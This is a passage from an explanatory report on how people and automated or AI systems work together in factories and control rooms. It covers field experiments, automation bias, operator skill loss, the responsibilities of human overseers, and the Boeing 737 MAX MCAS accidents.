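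| Per 200 boards | Workers with only the score | Workers with the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that the worker corrected | 4.3 of 5 | 4.8 of 5 |
| Right answers that the worker overruled | 12.7 of 195 | 2.7 of 195 |
| Errors left at the end | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Workers who saw only the AI's score and workers who also saw a heatmap were both very good at correcting the AI's mistakes. The score-only group still made the result worse, because they also overruled the AI when it was right, and it was right 39 times as often as it was wrong. The heatmap helped mainly by preventing needless overrides, and it did not slow workers down, since both groups took about five seconds per board.

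The heatmap group had higher balanced accuracy than the AI but caught almost the same share of faulty boards, 93.0% compared with 92.9%. The workers corrected nearly all of the AI's misses, but they must also have approved about as many faulty boards that it had correctly flagged. If a missed fault costs much more than a needless rejection, balanced accuracy overstates how much the factory gained.

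Heatmaps raised the balanced accuracy of factory workers by 7.7 percentage points and that of people hired online, who had no factory experience, by 6.3 points. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare them with what they know, but perhaps a heatmap mostly shows people where to look. In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps also improved balanced accuracy. The radiologists accepted more of the AI's right answers but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, 51% compared with 58% without heatmaps. An explanation that helps people override an AI's mistakes on circuit boards may therefore just make them more likely to agree with it on another task.

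### What the person knows

At the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what sequence. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution, while others found the instructions too complicated to follow exactly or didn't want to follow them. A worker might take a larger box because a bulky coat won't fit in the recommended one, or because they can't work out how to fit six items into it, so the company can't tell from the box alone whether the worker was right.

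On average, these departures made packing slower. Sun and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. Workers packed the boxes under both algorithms, so the experiment didn't measure how either the machine or the workers would perform alone. But it shows that a company can learn from overrides even when it can't tell which were justified.

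*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on a large retailer's own data, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little past data or when the environment was very uncertain. They could make forecasts worse when colleagues pressured them or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy. For example, a sales manager who knows the market well may still have a reason to raise the forecast if they have a target to meet.

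The stock-ordering game is different because the players had no private information. They and the language model received the same stock levels, demand history and product description. People tended to depart from the model's recommendation after a spike in demand, when the season changed and, in one game, when orders went missing. The model sometimes overlooked the missing orders, and people then ordered more than it recommended. These records show when people intervened, but not that every intervention improved the result.

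The reason people help affects how long their advantage lasts. If they help because they interpret the same facts differently, a better model may leave them with less to correct. A worker who can see something missing from the model's data, such as the coat, keeps an advantage until a camera supplies that information.

### How large the change is

Supply chain planners commonly adjust a statistical forecast of demand to account for market information. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined such adjustments at four companies. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate and larger ones more accurate. The study compared the adjusted forecasts with the software's original forecasts, but not with forecasts that planners made without software.

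This is likely because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when a number just looks low. If so, telling planners to make bigger changes would not help, because the size of a change only reflects what they know. It makes more sense to discourage small changes, for instance by having the software prompt for a reason.

Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and that planners more often made them in the wrong direction. They interpret this as a general bias towards optimism. In an earlier version of the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reported that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news. So a large upward change deserves more scrutiny than its size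 alone would suggest.

Store managers also override the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a seminar paper on a field experiment, reports that managers put off orders when an automatic system recommended them and rushed to order when it recommended none. A company that checked only order quantities would miss this.

A company can use its records to predict which overrides will do harm, instead of applying a simple rule about size. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied human changes to automatic prices at one of Europe's largest online retailers, in two field experiments with around 700,000 products. Some changes improved the company's results and others harmed them. The researchers found that algorithms could predict the quality of a change, so the company could block the bad ones and still benefit from its experts' knowledge. This approach is promising,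 but it may block an especially valuable override when an expert responds to something that has never happened before, because the records contain nothing similar.

### Who goes first

People and algorithms can also take turns. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), all at the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, tested this in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Players searched for a "recipe", the combination of pressure, power, gas flows and other settings that etches a hole of the right shape into a silicon wafer. Because real experiments are expensive, the researchers used a simulator and charged each player $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

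Three senior and three junior process engineers played. The best reached the target after spending $105,000. Three algorithms then played 100 times each, starting with no knowledge of the process, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. To save computing time, the researchers stopped all but one of the other attempts at $105,000. The one they let continue reached the target at $739,000.

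The researchers then gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings to search. The total cost followed a V shape:

- At the earliest handover, the algorithms still had too little to go on. All three cost more than the engineer alone in most attempts.
- At the middle handover, the best algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, about half the engineer's cost alone.
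- At later handovers the total rose again, because the engineer's additional experiments cost more than they saved.

The best time for the engineer to hand over to the algorithm is when spending another $1,000 on the engineer's experiments would save only $1,000 on the algorithm's. The engineers made rapid progress at first because they understood the physics, but then struggled to meet all the requirements at once. They almost always changed one or two settings at a time, whereas the algorithms changed many together.

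This is the clearest case of synergy among the experiments described here, because Kanarik and colleagues measured the engineer alone, the algorithms alone and the combination. But they found the best handover point by trying five, and a company with a new process would have to choose one in advance, which they acknowledge nobody yet knows how to do. They also expect that algorithms with some built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier. Once an algorithm has taken over, the engineer no longer chooses recipes. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to resist stepping in when the algorithm's choices look strange, because intervening could raise the cost.

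Later work on thin films of gallium oxide reversed the order. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm searched for the best growth conditions and the researchers extracted a rule from its results. A person then followed the rule without optimising software, adjusting one setting after another, and nearly matched the algorithm's best result after 58 runs. A skilled experimenter might have done well without the rule too. Still, the person got a method they could understand, which the engineers in the etching study did not get from their algorithms.

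### What company accounts leave out

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook, which Business Standard summarises, gives examples from working factories. One is ACG, the pharmaceutical company whose operators refine the models that recommend their machine settings. ACG has equipment more than 60 years old and makes over 5,000 product variants. Before it had these models, operators set up the machines from experience, with inconsistent results. ACG trained the models on more than two years of data. The summary gives no figures for yield or errors. To learn what its operators add, ACG would have to compare batches run on the models' settings alone, batches run on the operators' own settings, and batches run on the settings they produce together.

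At the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, new technicians wear glasses that display manuals, diagnostics and suggested solutions, and they check and improve the AI's suggestions. The company reports that this has halved their training time. The summary mentions no group that trained over the same period without the glasses, so better manuals or more experienced recruits could also have shortened the training. A shorter course also doesn't show that technicians make fewer mistakes afterwards, or that their corrections improve on the AI's own suggestions.

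The published experiments have gaps as well:

| Setting | Person alone | Machine alone | Person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-ordering game | Only with the formula's advice | Yes | Yes |
| Procter & Gamble, product ideas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Siemens, circuit boards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lam Research, etching simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba, packing | No | No | Yes, with two algorithms |
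| Four companies, demand forecasts | No | Yes | Yes |

The only complete comparison comes from a simulator. The trials in data centres and chemical plants compared AI control with earlier operation, which is not a complete comparison.

Companies also have reasons to publish their successes and not their failures. Managers tend to cancel a failing project before anyone writes it up, and few companies want customers or competitors to read about one. The World Economic Forum developed its *Case studies* with leading organisations and presents them as examples of best practice. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it will rarely turn up a failure.

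This kind of selection can make a system that has no effect on average appear to raise output. Suppose 100 factories install such a system, and the changes in their output follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. If only factories with a gain of more than 5% publish their results, about 16 will do so, and their average gain will be 7.6%, even if every report is accurate.

Preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the data, prevents part of the problem. The stock-ordering game and the Procter & Gamble and Siemens experiments were all preregistered, so the researchers could not easily drop a disappointing comparison. But preregistration doesn't affect which companies let researchers in, and a company that doubts its system has little reason to invite them.

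### Faults too rare to show in an average

In the Siemens experiment, 14% of the boards were faulty. A worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time. If only one board in 1,000 were faulty, that worker would be right 99.9% of the time without catching any faults. This is why Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy and reported fault detection separately. Many companies instead report yield or average output, which faults this rare barely change.

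The score in the stock-ordering game can also hide bad results because it counts every loss as zero. For example, a player who scored 0.6 in nine games and −3 in the tenth would average 0.24 if losses counted. Counting the loss as zero raises that average to 0.54, which is higher than that of a player who scored 0.5 in all ten games. Baek and colleagues had a sensible reason for this choice, since a few extreme losses would otherwise have dominated the average, but a company would still have to pay for those losses.

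A trial may also end too soon to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a new controller saves €100 per batch but ruins one batch in 1,000, at a cost of €200,000. On average, the factory loses €100 per batch. A trial of 1,000 batches has a 37% chance of containing no ruined batch, in which case the company will truthfully report that it saved €100,000. Trials that include a ruined batch are less likely to become case studies, which makes rare faults even harder to see.

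The same problem makes it hard to judge the people who are supposed to catch such faults. If no batch is ruined during a trial, an operator who would have prevented a ruined batch looks no better than one who wouldn't have, and any good setpoints either of them overrode count against them. A factory can learn more by planting known faults, such as a few defective boards among the good ones, and counting how many the operator and the machine each catch. This gives results within days, although people who know about the test may watch more carefully than on an ordinary night shift.

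## Why supervisors miss faults and struggle to take over

The furnace operator watches a machine that is almost always right and has to step in when it isn't. In 1983 Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, called the watching part of such a job "humanly impossible". She also thought automation made stepping in harder than it had been when people ran the process themselves.

### The argument of "Ironies of Automation"

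Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has four steps:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
2. The rest usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process. The operator then needs more skill than usual and has more to do than usual.
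4. Operators acquire and keep that skill by running the process, which they no longer do.

She concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

The third step is hard to dispute. The fourth depends on how quickly people lose a skill and whether they can practise it elsewhere. The argument matters less where stopping the process is simple and cheap, because the plant can shut down automatically. It matters most for systems such as an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep stable.

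Bainbridge saw a further problem in asking people to check a computer's decisions. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and weigh more factors. An operator can't follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. At the furnace, the operator can see that a setpoint of 1,500 °C is absurd, but not that 1,235 °C would have been better than 1,250 °C.

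In the early 1980s, most people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have. The refinery company ENEOS now says it uses AI partly because it has fewer experienced operators, so the later generation is now at work in at least one industry.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

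Bainbridge, citing studies N.H. Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

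A good controller can also hide a fault from someone who is watching closely. Suppose one of the furnace's burners slowly clogs. The controller opens the fuel valve a little further each day, so the temperature stays at its setpoint. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to fall, and the operator sees the first sign of a problem that is weeks old. Bainbridge proposed having the automatic system check for unusual movements of its own controls, such as the valve, as well as for unusual temperatures.

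Complacency is a different problem. It means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so a supervisor who checks less because the system is reliable enough to justify it is not complacent.

Suppose the furnace's software produces 100 outputs a shift and 99.9% of them are right. The operator encounters one error every ten shifts on average, and there is a 37% chance that ten shifts in a row contain no errors. If each check takes a minute, the operator spends an average of nearly 17 hours on checks for every error.

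A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check reveals this, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and a minute's check costs €1. An error costs the steelworks €20,000, so a check is worth €18 to the steelworks. The operator loses much less from an error, perhaps the equivalent of €250 in reprimands and awkward meetings, and for them the same check is worth about 23 cents. It is sensible for the operator to skip it and spend the minute on work that the manager will notice today.

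If the software had been right only 99% of the time, a check would have been worth €2.25 to the operator, who would have kept checking. The next table compares the two systems:

| Per shift | 99% right, operator checks | 99.9% right, operator checks | 99.9% right, operator has stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Errors that get through | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Cost of those errors | €2,000 | €200 | €2,000 |
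| Cost of checking | €100 | €100 | €0 |

The steelworks has bought software that makes a tenth as many errors, but as many errors reach the furnace as before, so the only benefit is the time the operator saves. If an error cost the steelworks only €500, however, a check would be worth 45 cents, and the steelworks would be better off with the operator skipping it.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

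*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested how carefully people check an automated assistant. Participants used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the system that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile, the operator has two side tasks, one of which is to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

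In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and then completed five blocks of 40 minutes. A control group of 14 did everything by hand. The other 42 had an assistant in the three middle blocks. It either only diagnosed the fault, also listed the necessary actions, or did both and carried out the actions once the student approved. Its first 18 diagnoses were right and the 19th was wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the assistant was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

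| Assistant | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnoses and lists actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnoses and acts after approval | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

In the control group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the assistant caused most of the 18 mistakes. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong output because it came from a machine.

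Over time, the students looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still called up 93.5% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Most of this change looks like efficiency. However, they skipped more steps when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The group whose assistant also acted for them skipped the most steps on these hard cases. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of a check against its likely benefit.

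Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had called up every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Five students had followed the assistant even though they had looked at all the evidence. Four of them couldn't report that evidence correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

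If a company requires operators to open certain screens before they approve a setpoint, its records will show that they opened the screens but not whether they took in what was there. The time they spend on each screen may be a better sign of whether they did, especially if it never changes.

Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar assistants in which the share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from 21% to 75%. In a more recent Ohio State University study of 450 participants from nursing, accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50–60% and wrong ones worsened it by more than 100%, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers write in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that experts, too, struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

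Taken at face value, the Ohio State percentages imply that such an AI helps on average if it is right more than about two-thirds of the time. This agrees with *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, which found that most research shows better overall performance with decision support. Automation bias is therefore a poor reason to reject a good system, but it matters where the harm from one wrong output can outweigh the benefit of many right ones.

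### The opposite mistake

People also reject good advice, which does more harm as systems improve. In 2025 Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey published "Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance" in IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites the paper on the same performance loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI outperformed the person, and gives examples including baggage screening and face matching.

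In-Mind suggests three causes. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. They underestimate how accurate the system is, even after seeing the statistics. They also trust advice from a person more than the same advice from a machine. All three are plausible, and the first would be hard to remove, because a company that puts someone in charge of a furnace should expect them to use their own judgment.

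Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, asked 127 participants to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid, and varied the aid's reliability. They compared the results with the best possible performance from combining one's own judgement with the aid's advice. Participants always fell short of this, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

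Operators are likely to override highly reliable software needlessly. If the furnace operator overrides one output in 100, that is ten overrides in ten shifts, but the software makes only one error on average in that time. About nine of the ten overrides are therefore needless, even if the operator catches every error.

People follow machines too readily in some tasks and overrule them too often in others. Someone who compares two photographs of a face forms their own opinion and can weigh it against the machine's. The students at the simulated capsule had to call up each reading separately while keeping up with their side tasks, so it was easier to agree with the machine. The furnace operator could make both mistakes in one shift, by accepting 99 outputs without reading them and changing the hundredth on a hunch. In both cases, the operator can't tell which outputs are wrong, so urging them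 to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would only replace one mistake with the other.

### Losing track of the process

An operator who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of it, including what will probably happen next and what they plan to do about it. Bainbridge noted that this picture takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

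In the earlier example of a furnace with a faulty sensor, the slabs are ruined after 15 minutes, and the operator needs 14 minutes to intervene, including five for diagnosis. Five minutes may be realistic for someone who has followed the furnace all evening. An operator who has been looking elsewhere would use all the available time just to understand what the furnace is doing, even without the flood of alarms that a serious fault can cause.

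In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a planning task with automated decision support and then without it. According to Manzey and colleagues, people took longer to decide after they lost the support, and the delay was greatest for the group whose system had resembled the capsule assistant that acted after approval.

Mode confusion is a narrower problem. Many controllers have several modes in which the same action has different effects, so an operator who is mistaken about the mode will be surprised by the result. For instance, a furnace controller might hold a temperature in automatic mode and a fixed valve position in manual mode. Suppose an operator finds the faulty sensor and lowers the setpoint, but a colleague switched the controller to manual an hour ago, so the valve does not move. If the operator waits five minutes for the furnace to cool before checking the mode, the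 14 minutes become 19, and the slabs are lost.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the same kind of problem when their position display switched from satellite signals to an estimate. A prominent mode indicator may not be enough to prevent it. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked airline pilots' eyes in a simulator in 2007. Manzey and colleagues report that these pilots looked at the mode indicator and still made errors about the mode, much as the students looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in. A mode change that interrupts the operator, or a controller that rejects a setpoint it will not use, would depend less on the operator's attention.

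### Losing the skill

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who have only watched the process for a long time may control it like beginners. When it responds oddly, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy adjustment is the cause.

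The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues could measure such a loss of skill because all the students worked by hand in the first and last blocks. Students whose assistant had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the oxygen in range considerably better at the end than at the start. Those whose assistant had also carried out the actions did slightly worse. But they had lost none of their ability to find the cause of a fault. They had kept practising diagnosis, at least by checking the assistant's, but had stopped controlling the oxygen by hand.

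This result supports Bainbridge's fourth step and makes it more precise, because people lost skill at the part of the work they had stopped doing. The effect was weak, and the comparison barely reached statistical significance. But the students went without practice for only two hours, while a plant operator may go without it for years, so Manzey and colleagues think the experiment may understate the loss in real work.

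### Whether more automation makes failures worse

These mechanisms suggest that automating more of a task improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found this trade-off in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They compared systems by their degree of automation, which means how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine does in place of the person.

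Which effect matters more to a plant depends on how often failures occur. Suppose more automation saves €50 a shift, or about €55,000 a year with three shifts a day, but raises the chance that the operator mishandles a failure from 20% to 40%. If a mishandled failure costs €500,000, each failure then costs €100,000 more on average. The extra automation pays only if failures occur less often than about once every 22 months.

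Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off in simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find it, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- Professional operators may know the process well enough to cope when a system fails. A student who learned the task yesterday can't fall back on years of experience.
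- Control rooms have crews, procedures and many independent displays, so one person's lapse does less damage.
- A change in the automation of one system is a small part of a nuclear operator's work, but it may be nearly all of a student's task in a laboratory.
- Studies with professional crews are usually small and can miss a real effect. If automation doubled the share of crews that mishandle a failure from 20% to 40%, and each crew faced one failure, a study would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each crew with itself would require fewer.

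The laboratory evidence is also mixed. In the capsule experiment, the students with the most automated assistant were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, although with groups of 14 the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which one assistant acted by itself unless the operator vetoed the action. People who had used it coped better when it broke down completely. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the veto period was fixed and they gained nothing by answering quickly. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a forced pause could help the operator of a human-on-the-loop system.

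I expect the trade-off at most industrial sites, where one operator works with a new AI system and rarely practises for its failure. The nuclear result is a good reason not to assume it is unavoidable. If training explains why the professionals coped, a company can get the same protection by training its operators, but neither study isolated the effect of training.

### Practice by hand and on simulators

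Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. The capsule experiment supports this indirectly, because the students who kept carrying out the actions kept improving at them.

Practice of this kind may cost little. At the JSR chemical plant described earlier, the AI system used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control had. If operators took over for half an hour in every eight-hour shift, and were as efficient as before, the steam used to hold the level would rise by about 4%. The plant would keep most of the saving, and operators would still be able to set the valves if the AI failed. But practice during normal operation teaches ordinary control, and operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally.

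Simulators can produce abnormal conditions safely. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast and accurate reactions required a realistic and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers haven't thought of. She therefore wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems, and found it ironic that plants trained people to follow instructions and then relied on them to act intelligently. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

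Practice doesn't help with faults that do their damage within seconds. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

### Training with deliberate faults

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives the best evidence for any of these remedies. They divided 88 students into four groups of 22, all with the assistant that acted after approval. For two groups it made a mistake at the very start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it then made a mistake for everyone. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis:

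| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake by the assistant | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the assistant make one early mistake reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to under 5%. All the students had been warned that the assistant could be wrong, so seeing a mistake had an effect that the warning alone did not. Students who had seen a mistake also checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4% compared with 92.0%, and this difference lasted for the whole session. However, the numbers of mistakes are small, and the session lasted only two hours.

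Bainbridge had considered raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the computer. In the experiment, trust fell sharply after the first mistake but recovered over the next 15 to 20 correct diagnoses, and participants kept checking carefully. A few faults during training therefore seem to do little lasting harm to trust. They also give people the feedback on right and wrong answers that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments.

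A company can go further and plant faults in everyday work. If the furnace software produces one error in ten shifts and engineers add one false output to every shift, the operator faces 11 times as many errors. In the earlier example, a check would then be worth about €2.50 to the operator, if missing a planted fault had the same consequences as missing a real one. Engineers must ensure that a planted setpoint never reaches the furnace, even if the operator approves it. This is easy with a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop the faults have to stay in the simulator. Operators may also get better at spotting only the kinds of fault that engineers tend to plant.

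The Ohio State researchers recommend something similar before a system goes into use. According to Ohio State News, they want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, and to see how people respond when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. Testing operators only with a working system will not show a company how they respond when it fails.

### Displays that show the system's limits

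Operators who can't tell which outputs are wrong should benefit from knowing where the system is weak. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that such explanations improved joint performance. The task is closer to control-room work than most because the situation keeps changing while people work.

At the furnace, the display might warn that the software estimates slab temperatures poorly in the first hour after a stop. Suppose that hour contains 10 of the shift's 100 outputs and 80% of the errors. Checking only those ten takes a tenth of the time needed to check all 100, and the operator may still catch most of the errors. In the earlier example, the probability of an error in that hour is 0.8%, so a check is worth €1.80 to the operator and they have a reason to make it.

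In-Mind also recommends showing confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", because people often struggle to use percentages. Either form works only if the system has some sign that it may be wrong. In the simulated timber dryer, none of the AI agents identified the drifting moisture sensor, so none could have warned an operator about it.

A display can also be too easy to understand. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. She wondered whether operators would learn less about the process from a display they understand at a glance. If so, the display that works best in normal operation may leave them less prepared when something goes wrong.

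### Judging before seeing the answer

Some companies may want operators to write down their own judgement before the AI's answer appears. Having to commit to a setpoint makes operators think for themselves and gives them some practice each time. But this only counters automation bias, or the dominance trap that Campagner and colleagues warn of. In all seven medical studies they analysed, doctors judged first, yet in four they rejected so much good advice that doctor and AI together did worse than the AI alone. Where operators already override the AI too often, judging first could entrench the habit.

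Independent judgements also take time. If each takes three minutes, judging 100 outputs takes five hours of every shift. The steelworks could instead ask for independent judgements of ten randomly chosen outputs, which would take half an hour and show how often the operator and the software disagree.

A less demanding variant gives people part of the reasoning and leaves them to finish it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments in which 474 people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. They received the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The researchers conclude that partial explanations can be valuable where relying too much on AI is the main danger. However, people who enjoy thinking hard gained more from the explanations than others did, and a company can't assume that a given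 operator is one of them.

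## Who has authority and who answers for the result

An operator who writes down a judgement before seeing the software's answer also leaves a record of who decided what. If the slabs are ruined, the steelworks can look up who approved the setpoint. But the record doesn't show whether that person could have prevented the damage.

### What a responsible person needs

Someone responsible for a machine needs information about what it is doing, the authority to stop or change it, the competence to judge whether they should, and enough time to act. If any of these is missing, the person is in charge on paper but can't control the result.

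| Missing | What happens at the furnace |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the proposed setpoint, but not that a sensor has read low since its repair |
| Authority | The operator sees the problem, but only the shift manager may stop the furnace |
| Competence | The operator has the readings and the stop button, but has never run the furnace by hand and can't tell a fault from a normal swing |
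| Time | The operator would make the right decision two minutes too late |

If the steelworks meets each of the operator's four needs on 90% of occasions, and the gaps occur independently, the operator has all four only 66% of the time. More of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, an extra screen is useless to an operator who has no time to read it.

Companies easily overestimate how much authority they have given operators. An operator may hesitate to press a stop button if every stop costs €40,000 in lost production and leads to an unpleasant meeting. Authority to stop a machine also doesn't always include authority to change it. An operator might override the same bad setpoint every night for a year because only the engineers are allowed to correct the formula that produces it.

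A company can divide the four needs among several people, but each handover takes time. In the earlier faulty-sensor example, the operator had 15 minutes to intervene and needed 14. If only the shift manager may lower the setpoint, and the operator needs four minutes to reach and brief her, the total rises to 18 minutes and the steelworks loses the slabs.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) similarly holds that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Intentions are a useful addition, because the furnace operator could have made the check but had little reason to when it was worth only 23 cents. The four needs listed earlier are therefore necessary for control but don't guarantee it.

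They also help settle who should answer for a failure. If the operator lacked one of them, whoever could have supplied it bears at least part of the responsibility.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the first in Indonesia and the second in Ethiopia, and 346 people died. Both aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was a fixed rule and involved no AI:

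1. A sensor measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse this movement with switches on the control column.
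4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the reading was still too high.

The reading from a faulty sensor stayed too high, so the pilots had to undo the same movement repeatedly. On the Indonesian aircraft, flown by Lion Air, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off.

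KNKT found that the flight manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for them to respond. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. The crew therefore had authority over the aircraft but lacked the information to understand what it was doing.

Boeing had judged a single sensor acceptable because it assumed that the pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond quickly. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots in the tests therefore had an easier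 problem to diagnose than the pilots in the accidents.

The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. The crew cut off the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely, which shows that recovery was possible. But their written report left out important symptoms and the step that had worked, so the next crew did not benefit from their experience.

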